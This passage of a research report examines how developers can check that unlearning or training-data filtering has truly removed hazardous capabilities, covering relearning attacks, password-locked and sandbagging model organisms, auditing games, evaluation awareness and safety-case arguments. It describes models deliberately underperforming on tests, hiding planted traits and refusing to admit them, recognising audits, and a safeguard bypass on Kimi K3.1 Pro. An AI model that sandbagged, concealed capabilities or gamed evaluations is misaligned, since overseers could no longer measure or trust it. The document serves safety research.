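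### What relearning does for coverage

Relearning partly avoids the problem of covering every prompt. If one shared mechanism suppresses all the biology answers, training the model on some of them can switch it off. The developer can then get the rest by asking plain questions, without having to find the one framing out of 160 that gets past the mechanism. Relearning can also take less computation than searching for prompts. Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks mostly took between 1 and 16 forward and backward passes through the model, while their standard prompt search took at least 5,120 forward passes.

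The developer has to choose the data, settings and budget for a relearning attack, and a poor choice of any of them can hide surviving knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method built to resist fine-tuning, and recovered the knowledge after an unusually wide search over learning rates and training lengths. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that LoRA restored forgotten names faster than training all the weights. Longer training doesn't always help, and in Hu and colleagues' TOFU experiment the attack's success fell after about 40 steps. Deeb and Roger also warn that their attack could fail on a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model, because recovering one fact wouldn't help recover the others.

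The test still depends on the questions. If the generator omits a subject, that subject will be missing from both the 800 training questions and the 200 test questions, so the test can miss knowledge the model still has. Repetitive questions cause the opposite error, because a random split puts near-duplicates in both sets. The model can then learn an answer in training and repeat it in the test, and the developer will mistake this for recovered knowledge unless a reference model gets the same training.

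## Is a capability gone if the model was never trained on it?

Relearning attacks succeed when unlearning leaves knowledge in the weights. A developer can try to keep that knowledge out by filtering hazardous documents from the training data.

Filtering the training data gives the developer a second kind of evidence. If no training document contained a fact, and the model can't infer it from the rest of its training data, then no framing, language or number of attempts will draw it out. This applies to all 160 ways of asking each question in the earlier example, including the ones nobody tried. It doesn't apply to methods that supply the fact, such as a search engine or further training, and it holds only if the filter caught every document that mattered. The developer still has to look for what was missed, but a collection of documents is easier to search than all the possible ways of eliciting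 a fact.

### What a filter can miss

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data in two stages to remove the kind of biology that WMDP tests. The first stage searches each document for keywords, which Llama 3.3 70B compiled from 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total, go on to a small classifier that judges whether they concern the hazardous subject. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

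The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data. The strictest filter didn't use the classifier and removed every document that the keywords flagged, 8–9% of the total. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one outside biology. When the researchers scored each answer to a WMDP question separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

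On multiple-choice questions, filtering lowered scores less than the best post-training method did. The format may partly explain this, since always picking the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues had already discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the original 1,273.

These models allow the comparison that WMDP lacked, because the same architecture was trained with and without the material. But WMDP's forget set shaped the filter's keyword list, and WMDP also supplied the test questions, so a hazardous topic missing from WMDP could pass the filter and never come up in the test. A model also wrote the keyword list, and it may have left out unusual terms for the same reasons that models leave out unusual questions when they write tests.

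Small error rates matter too. If a corpus contains 100,000 relevant documents and the filter catches 99% of them, 1,000 remain in the training data. Only a test can show whether the model can learn the subject from those scattered documents, so filtered models still need testing.

Outsiders usually can't use a model's training history as evidence, because they can't see the data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

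### The cost of putting it back

Someone who has the weights can train a filtered model on the missing material. The relearning cost, C(M, s), is the smallest amount of training that brings model M to a score of s. Researchers measure it in tokens, computation, money or expert-written data, and usually set s to the score of an untouched model that saw everything. For an unlearned model, the useful comparison is

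C(unlearned model, s) / C(reference model, s)

A ratio well below 1 means that knowledge survived. A perfectly filtered model is itself a reference model, so its ratio is 1 by definition, and the absolute cost matters more than the ratio.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on WMDP's biology forget set for two passes (10,000 steps and 305 million tokens). The models substantially resisted learning the material throughout, while post-training methods usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on encyclopedia text didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous material.

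O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single modern GPU and costs about $50, if the attacker already has the data.

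O'Brien and colleagues think that getting the data may be an attacker's main obstacle, since WMDP was already expensive to make and truly hazardous material would be harder to assemble. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker may not need expert-written exam questions, and text that a filter removes from a public web crawl is still on the web. The obstacle is greater for knowledge that nobody has published, but then the filter has nothing to remove.

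### Harder to teach than a model that never learned

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make a removed subject even harder to restore by actively making the model worse at it during training. Medicine served as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous field. They used a classifier to rank web documents by medical content and removed the most medical ones, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. This did only limited damage to the model's performance on other subjects.

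They then fine-tuned each model on medical research articles from PubMed and counted the tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed articles. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The table gives these counts in millions.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during training | Suppression compared with filtering alone |
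|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

The strongest of the four claims about a missing capability was that restoring it takes as much training as teaching it to a reference model. The largest suppressed model needs 20 times as much training as a model whose training data mostly left out the subject. Missing knowledge alone can't explain a ratio above 1, so the suppression must also have made the subject harder to learn.

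Suppression can make a capability harder to relearn without removing the knowledge behind it. In the smallest model, it made relearning harder even when the training data was unfiltered and included medical text throughout. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that a larger unfiltered model might have enough capacity to keep its medical knowledge despite the suppression. Difficulty in relearning is therefore weaker evidence of absence than it seems, unless the developer also knows what the model was trained on.

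Scores before fine-tuning can be even more misleading. In another test on the smallest model, Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and suppression share the optimiser's running statistics, which affect the size and direction of each update. The loss on medical text rose by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when they kept the statistics separate. The model trained with shared statistics appeared to have lost far more medical knowledge, but it needed slightly less fine-tuning to recover it and had also lost much more biology knowledge.

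The absolute figures are small here as well. With filtering alone, the model matched the loss of an unfiltered model after fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of PubMed text, about the length of a novel. With suppression, it took 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the model's original training. A novel's worth of text is too little to teach medicine, and the unfiltered model had received no PubMed fine-tuning, so much of the early improvement probably came from adapting to the style of research articles. Suppression's advantage isn't only stylistic, though, because the two largest suppressed models still scored lower than the filtered ones on medical exam questions at the end of a longer attack.

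### Does filtering last longer in larger models?

In Glarou and Jaggi's results, the number of tokens needed to undo filtering alone fell slightly as models grew, but the amount of computation rose about sevenfold because a larger model needs more of it to process each token. With suppression, both the number of tokens and the amount of computation rose.

Maiwald and colleagues studied a wider range of model sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They used protein language models, which learn to predict missing amino acids in a protein much as other language models predict missing words. They trained models on data without viral proteins, compared them with unfiltered models of the same size, and then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins.

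Filtering had more effect on larger models. One task was to predict how mutations change viral proteins, scored by rank correlation with laboratory measurements. Filtering lowered the correlation by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion, with no significant loss in smaller models. The gap grew because the unfiltered models improved more with size. Between the smallest and the largest size, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

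Recovery also took more computation in larger models. Restoring the ability to predict viral sequences took 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters, 4.1–4.6 at 650 million and 14–24 at 3 billion, where one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Even the largest amount costs less than $80 in computing time.

Some of this increase comes from larger models needing more computation per token, rather than from greater durability. The 3-billion-parameter model needs 4.1 times as much computation per token as the 650-million-parameter one, and its recovery cost was 3 to 6 times as high, so recovery may not have taken more tokens in the larger model. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of parameters, restoring the capability in a 3-trillion-parameter model would cost up to about $80,000. That would stop many individuals but few organisations. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates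 a thousandfold beyond the data, and because Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once.

### What a cost curve can bound

A relearning curve plots a model's score against the amount of further training. The point where the curve reaches the target score puts an upper limit on how much training an attacker needs, because anyone with the same data could repeat the attack. A developer who wants to claim that a capability is hard to restore needs a lower limit, which the curve can't provide because a better attack might need less training. If the score is still below the target when the experiment ends, at 10,000 steps for instance, this shows only that this particular attack needs more training.

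The limit also applies only to the resource plotted on the axis. Maiwald and colleagues did not count the resources needed to find the data, which is reasonable for protein sequences because most are public. When data is scarce, a curve in GPU-hours could greatly understate what an attack requires, though computing may be all that matters to an attacker who already has the data.

An average across a subject can hide the parts that take the least compute to recover. In the 650-million-parameter model, one group of viral proteins took at least 4.1 exaFLOPs to recover, while two others had caught up by the first check, after at most 0.6 exaFLOPs. A developer should therefore plot a separate curve for each part of the subject and focus on the parts that would help an attacker most.

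Scores can also rise without any recovery of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with false biology, then trained models on the result. They expected this to reduce the models' knowledge, but it often raised their scores. They suspect that training on any text resembling biology helped the models find shortcuts in the questions. Errors of this kind make a capability look easier to restore than it is, which is safer for a developer than the opposite error.

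Finally, a curve that measures training doesn't cover an attacker who puts the missing facts in the prompt.

### When the prompt supplies the facts

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with another model-written suite, 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented models from doing well even then, so it complements filtering. No combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

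The result shows that a filtered model can still read, but it shows much less about whether the model could use the information, because the generator was instructed to write questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person with a search tool could look up the same facts without a model. That is a fair reply when the model only finds and repeats a passage. It is less convincing when the hard part is applying the passage to a problem, a skill the model could have learned from harmless text.

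### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Computer hacking depends heavily on skills of this kind. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters whose weights would be publicly downloadable. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding skills. It wanted to avoid advancing the frontier of cyber capability with an open-weight release, a more modest aim than removing the capability.

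*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's unpublished test, in which models exploit real software flaws. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

The first figure is a useful baseline because it shows what the same model could do with the data left in. The released model fails on 19% of tasks, compared with 9.5% for the uncut version, but it still achieves more than four fifths of that version's improvement over K3. Leaving out the hacking data therefore fell far short of making the model unable to hack.

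The company's explanation is that general coding skill carries over to cyber tasks. This is plausible, since finding a flaw in a program is close to ordinary debugging. But K3 was already good at general coding and was still weak at exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned largely from the outputs of Claude models, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so its training data contained little such material. If so, K3's coding skill hadn't carried over very far. K3.1 Pro may have become good enough at coding for the skill to carry over, or its reinforcement learning may have included tasks that weren't labelled as cyber tasks but taught much the same skills.

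The knowledge may also have been in the model from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on a large body of text. The cuts couldn't affect anything K3 had already been trained on, so "never trained on it" is too strong a description of K3.1 Pro. The extra training may have taught the model to use cyber knowledge it already had. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report.

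Outside tests of K3.1 Pro since then have measured how easily someone can overcome the model's refusals, not how well it writes exploits. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for harmful help, but with up to 99.4% once the researchers got around its safeguards. For the older K3, NIST, the US standards agency, published preliminary results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. Running that benchmark on K3.1 Pro would independently check the company's figures. Running it again after fine-tuning the model on cyber data would show how easily someone could recover the missing 9.5 points.

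### Absent facts and rebuilt skills

Yoon and colleagues call an ability a "derived capability" if it plausibly comes from the forget set but extends beyond the examples in it. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission and later has to remove their influence. The model might then fail every problem in that collection but still be better at mathematics from having trained on it. Yoon and colleagues recommend testing such a model on new problems that need the same skill and comparing it with a model that was never trained on the solutions.

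Most of K3.1 Pro's hacking skill seems to have come from the material that the company kept. If the cuts had covered all of the model's training, 81.0% would be exactly the score that successful removal should produce by Yoon and colleagues' standard, even though the model could still break into people's software. The removed data would then account for the other 9.5 points.

Filtering probably works best on facts that a model can't infer. O'Brien and colleagues propose that it suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require precise knowledge. In other research, models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. Writing exploits takes some precise knowledge and a lot of general ability, so filtering will probably weaken that skill but not remove it.

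In the protein experiment, training on permitted data made up for only part of the missing viral data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead.

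Filtering training data may do less to keep models from learning a skill as they improve. Marosi and Antal's chess models needed far less specific practice once they were good at chess in general. If hacking is similar, a filter that holds back one generation of models will be less effective on the next, so the developer can't assume that an old result applies to a more capable model.

Tests of a filtered model should therefore target derived skills as well as facts. A generator that works from the forget set will mostly write questions about the removed facts, and if the model fails those, that mainly confirms that the filter worked. The developer could instead start from the harmful task, list the abilities it requires, and test each one with and without the relevant reference material. A model that fails without the material but succeeds with it still has the skill, even though it has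 lost the facts.

In the biology example, one of those abilities is working out why an experiment failed. A model could learn this from harmless laboratory reports without reading anything about weapons. A filter strict enough to prevent this would have to remove much of ordinary experimental science.

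## How can we check that the tests would find a hidden capability?

The developer can find out how often a test suite would miss a surviving capability by running the suite on models in which somebody has deliberately hidden a capability. The detection rate is the share of these models in which the suite finds it.

The developer's 1,000 biology questions have passed only the easiest version of this check. The model answered 700 of them correctly before unlearning, when its knowledge was not hidden.

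### Planting faults in software

Software testers call a similar check mutation testing. They make many copies of a program, put one small fault in each, and run the test suite on every copy. A copy that fails at least one test counts as killed, and the mutation score is

killed copies / (all copies − equivalent copies)

An equivalent copy behaves exactly like the original despite the change, so no test could catch it.

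Mutation testing is stricter than measuring coverage, because a test can run a faulty line without checking its result. According to *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025), judging tests by coverage alone would have left Meta's platforms exposed to up to about half of the planted faults.

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) points out that planted faults are useful only if they resemble real ones. Some evidence suggests that they do in software. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites research in which test suites that caught more planted faults also tended to catch more real ones.

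A language model that has lost the capability it was supposed to hide is like an equivalent copy, because no test could find the capability in it. Whoever plants the capability therefore needs a way to show that it is still there.

### Models that need a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Because the models did the task well with the password, the researchers knew the capability was present. They then tried to bring it out without the password.

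The models are old and small, with about 7 billion parameters. When they had to write out a full answer, such as a program or a mathematical solution, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. On multiple-choice questions, this took a few hundred examples. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers, was less reliable. It worked poorly in mathematics because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

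Training on one locked subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject that had never been locked wasn't very effective at unlocking the others. A developer who trains the model on harmless tasks to avoid hazardous data may therefore miss a hidden capability, although training on harmless biology text undid most of the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested.

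Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models against jailbreaks, and say the models are a poor choice for evaluating prompt attacks. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made the hidden capability harder to reach by adding circuit breaking that takes effect when the password is absent. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) report in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* that the usual way of steering a model by adjusting its activations largely failed on these models.

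### The UK auditing game

A password-locked model is a stand-in for a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on a test. A model might sandbag to avoid restrictions, or because a dishonest developer trained it to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, adds that shallow unlearning could produce similar behaviour by accident, when a developer is trying to remove the capability.

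Taylor and colleagues split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which of them were sandbagging. The red team had trained two, Cedar and Oak, to sandbag by imitating a real, weaker model. Cedar underperformed on most tasks unless it saw a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. The other three models were benign, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

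The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes meant to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. It was right about only one of the five models, Oak. It suspected all three benign models and cleared Cedar. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it correctly flagged Cedar and cleared one of the benign models, but it lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak, so it ended with two of the five right.

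The table combines results from the game with analysis that both teams did afterwards.

| Method | Cedar | Oak | Benign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Smaller gains than some benign models | 8-point gain on hacking challenges | Often similar gains, even from irrelevant prompts |
| Deception probes | Raised scores on many tasks | No useful signal | False alarms, for example from double negatives |
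| Training on one solution to the same task | Full recovery | 35-point gain on hacking challenges | Mostly small gains, but some of 10 points or more |
| Training on one solution to a different task | Large gains from most tasks | Almost no gain | Gains of up to 10 points |

Training on the task itself was by far the best method. It would have exposed Oak too, but the blue team ran out of time to try it on the hacking challenges. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had worked in some earlier studies, recovered nothing.

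Training also raised some scores for reasons unrelated to sandbagging. Several models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe after seeing one game, because their opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves. Much of Oak's gain from training may not have come from the hidden capability, because training raised its score by 35 points and its password raised it by only 13. A developer can separate these effects by giving a reference model the same training, as in a relearning attack.

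The rules of the game barred the red team from submitting a benign model that scored more than five points below the model it came from. Taylor and colleagues say they needed this rule because they had no reliable way to verify that a model had really lost a capability. A model that scored much lower might have been sandbagging without even its makers knowing.

The exercise had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round, which is too few to give a reliable detection rate for any method. But it shows that a capable team can spend weeks of working time searching and still wrongly conclude that a model has no hidden capability.

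### Looking inside the model

Tan and colleagues tried to unlock models without retraining them. They recorded a model's activations on 40 questions, once while it answered honestly and once while it was sandbagging. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v. At one chosen layer, they then changed the activations h to

h + (t − h·v)v

where t is the average honest value along that direction. This moves the activations to the honest value along v and leaves everything else alone.

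The edit restored the capability in 28 of 33 runs on models that the researchers had locked by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In the median run, it closed 96% of the gap between locked and honest accuracy. It failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models, but a second method, which replays the model's stored response to the password, worked on those too.

Both methods start from an example of the model answering honestly. A tester who has the password can use it to get one, but can also use it to reveal the capability directly, without either method. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) instead writes the start of the model's reply for it, which partly recovers the hidden capability, and uses the result in place of an honest example. With an unlearned model, this step may recover nothing, which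 would leave no example to compare with.

Fine-tuning has a similar weakness when the hidden skill exceeds that of anyone who could demonstrate it. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Training on weak demonstrations and then applying reinforcement learning reliably recovered the hidden performance. According to a summary from MATS, a research fellowship programme, neither step was reliable alone, and the method depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment, because otherwise it can perform well in training and sandbag again afterwards.

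### Hidden tendencies

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of models with planted traits, but those traits are hidden tendencies, not capabilities. Researchers trained each of its 56 models to have one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An investigator model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each one and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding.

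With ordinary conversation alone, one of the investigator's ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. When the investigator could also read summaries of Petri conversations, the rate was 30.9%, although the investigator found some behaviours more often. The best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that examine the target's activations generally did worse than the best prompting tools.

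The Petri result partly reflects its standard scenarios, which mostly involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. A developer looking for an unrelated behaviour would need different scenarios.

Behaviour that a model doesn't try to hide is easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and flagged neither of the two benign models. This is encouraging, but a method that catches only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch all three one time in twenty.

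### Can the target tell that it is a test?

Most of these planted models underperform unless they see a password, whereas a model that sandbagged of its own accord would first have to recognise that it was being tested.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tests how easily Petri's conversations can be recognised as audits. A judge model was shown pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use. The realism win rate is how often the judge mistook the audit for real use, so 50% would mean it couldn't tell the difference. For coding tasks that tempted the target to cheat, the rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real codebases, tools and system prompts. Without these resources, the judge often described the audits as "too clean".

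Newer models are still good at spotting audits. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the auditor wrote several versions of each message, and a copy of the target model criticised them and chose the most realistic. The realism win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

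The more realistic conversations also strayed further from what they were meant to test. For GPT-5.5, a score for how closely the auditor followed its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. In a capability test, the auditor could drift from a difficult hazardous task to an ordinary one, and the target's failure to show the capability would then be very weak evidence that the capability had been removed.

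The win rate is a rough measure. Menon's *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile* found that a Sonnet 4.5 judge was 30 to 43 percentage points more likely to pick an audit as real when the audit came second in the pair. When the same judge rated transcripts one at a time, every audit scored below every real conversation. Win rates may therefore make audits look more realistic than they are.

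Single prompts are much harder to recognise. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), people compared a real prompt, a model-written one and one made from a template. They ranked the real prompt as the most human 39.2% of the time and the model-written one 36.1%. But *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that realistic prompts didn't make whole audits more realistic. The story of the conversation and its harmful subject still made it recognisable as a test.

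These studies compare model-written tests with real use, not with tests written by people, so they don't show that model-written tests are easier to recognise than human-written ones. A four-option exam question looks like a test whether a person or a model wrote it. An expert's test on dangerous biology might also be as easy to recognise as a model's. Kissane and colleagues found that even real conversations looked suspicious to their judge if they involved harmful requests.

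Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated when the audits became more realistic. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and Hong, 2025) reports that, in older models, rewriting test-like prompts to resemble real use reduced deception by about 25% and increased refusals by about 13%. More refusals would make a capability look weaker, so realism doesn't always help a capability test.

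Ahlqvist and colleagues write that current models rarely appear to game evaluations. For a developer testing an unlearned model today, searching too narrowly is probably a bigger problem than the model recognising the test, though this could change as models improve.

### Estimating what two generators missed

We can also use two generators to estimate how many ways of eliciting a capability remain unfound. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about half of the population.

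Suppose one generator finds 60 prompts that elicit a capability and another finds 50, with 40 in both sets. The first generator found 40 of the second one's 50, or 80%. If the two search independently, it should also have found about 80% of all the working prompts there are. The estimated total is therefore

60 × 50 / 40 = 75

Together they found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70, so about five remain.

The estimate is too low if both generators tend to find the same prompts, and different models do share many of their errors. Suppose there are 200 working prompts, and each generator has a 90% chance of finding each of the 50 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 150 unusual ones. Each generator will find about 60 prompts, with about 42 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 86 instead of 200. The overlap is large because both generators find most of the obvious prompts, even though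 they miss most of the unusual ones.

The estimate will instead be too high if the developer tells the second generator to avoid the first one's ideas, because this reduces the overlap. Like Good-Turing estimates, capture-recapture leaves out any kind of prompt that the generators never write, and its result depends on how the developer decides whether two prompts count as the same.

The developer hopes that neither generator will find a working prompt, but capture-recapture can't give an estimate in that case. The formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. Planted capabilities are more useful here because they show how often the suite finds a capability that is present.

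### Are planted capabilities like natural ones?

The detection rate for planted capabilities applies to a surviving capability only if the suite would find it about as easily. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to expect that planted capabilities are easier to find. A password lock may be a simple rule inside the model, while a natural failure to show a skill could depend on the context in complicated ways. They had also trained their models to do the hidden task well, which may leave the skill easy to recover.

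They tested one such difference by training tiny models that were locked from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that had been locked later by fine-tuning. The effect is modest, but the models had only 18 million parameters and were trained on a toy task.

Planted capabilities can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues' red team was trying to fool its opponents, and ordinary unlearning doesn't involve an opponent. Deeb and Roger found that, after unlearning, facts they had added by fine-tuning were harder to recover than facts from ordinary training.

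The way researchers plant a behaviour can matter as much as the method used to find it. In AuditBench, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool lost most of its advantage on models that had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. A single average would hide this difference, so developers should plant capabilities in several ways and report the detection rate for each.

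For unlearning, the most realistic models with a known hidden capability may be those in which unlearning failed. The developer could apply several unlearning methods to copies of the model and keep the copies in which relearning, compared with a reference model, shows that the knowledge survived. The prompt-based suite should then detect that knowledge in those copies.

Che and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this check. Tampering largely undid seven of the eight unlearning methods they tested, but the best prompt attack gained more than five points on only three of those seven. By this measure, a strong set of prompt attacks missed surviving knowledge for four of the seven methods.

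### What a detection rate allows a developer to conclude

The number of planted models limits how precise the rate can be. If the suite finds 45 of 50 planted capabilities, the measured rate is 90%, but the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is above about 80%. Fifty models locked in the same way also give much weaker evidence than fifty locked in different ways. The people who write the suite shouldn't see the planted models beforehand, because they could tune the suite to those models and make the rate look higher than it is.

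Let r be the detection rate, and π the probability, before testing, that the capability survived. If the suite never raises a false alarm, a negative result changes that probability to

π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + 1 − π)

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the capability survived removal. If the suite's detection rate is 90%, a negative result reduces that probability to about 9%. If the rate is 58%, as for AuditBench's best tool, the probability falls only to about 30%. And if the suite finds natural capabilities half as often as planted ones, a rate of 90% measured on planted capabilities means a rate of 45% on natural ones, and a negative result leaves a probability of about 35%.

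So even if the detection rate is high, a negative result doesn't prove that the capability is gone. The developer still has to defend the assumption that natural and planted capabilities are about equally easy to find. A low rate is easier to interpret. If the suite misses most of the capabilities planted with a simple password, the developer has little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in the unlearned model.

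## Which coverage arguments can a safety case rest on?

Test results can justify releasing a model only as part of an argument about who might misuse it, how, and why the tests would have revealed the danger. A safety case sets out this argument so that other people can challenge it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

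*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer can make into four types. An inability argument is that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if anyone could run it without restrictions. A control argument relies on measures such as monitoring. A trustworthiness argument relies on the model's good behaviour, and a deference argument relies on the judgment of AI advisers that have earned trust.

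Clymer and colleagues list unlearning as a form of control, although the developer with the unlearned biology model would presumably like to make an inability argument. They expect the developer to keep checking that the model hasn't reacquired the knowledge, and they require secure weights for every control argument. A developer who publishes the weights therefore can't rely on control, and has to show that the capability would stay gone whatever other people did to the model.

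### What an inability argument has to establish

Clymer and colleagues break an inability argument into six premises. Several involve proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for tasks too dangerous to test. One of their example proxy tasks for biological weapons is correctly answering more than half of a set of questions about weapon development.

| Premise | What the developer has to cover |
|---|---|
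| The red team has identified ways in which users or the model could cause the harm | Routes to the harm |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks can't follow any of these routes | The abilities that each route requires |
| The model fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning on them | Nothing further, since this is the test result |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out the model's abilities | Methods of elicitation |
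| The model will go on failing throughout its period of use | Later changes to the model |
| The red team is competitive with users and the model at finding routes | Routes that the red team missed |

Only one of the six premises is a test result. The other five are about coverage, and more probes of the same kind wouldn't help establish any of them.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The developer first describes threats, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the model helps a technical person without security training find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure with the skill of an apprentice security specialist.

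The developer then chooses proxy tasks for each threat. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how well people at each skill level do without the model. The model then attempts the tasks alone, with some human guidance, or as an assistant to a human. Finally, the developer has to show that the evaluators did enough to bring out the model's abilities. How much is enough depends on the attacker, since a novice will try fewer methods than a government agency.

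Each time the developer divides a claim into parts, the argument needs a further claim that the parts cover everything. Goemans and colleagues support some of these further claims with expert opinion, such as the claim that the developer has chosen the right threats. They assume others without evidence, such as the claim that poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons a test might understate a capability. They call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases.

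One of their divisions sorts cyberattacks into conventional and novel. It covers every attack by definition, but only because the novel category includes the attacks that nobody has thought of. A developer can't write tests for those, so the template relies on monitoring after release to catch them.

Under the template, developers should also test the easiest threats first, because a model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with sophisticated ones. This is sensible for an ordinary model but risky after unlearning, which may suppress textbook answers and leave more advanced skills usable.

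### Can tests set an upper limit?

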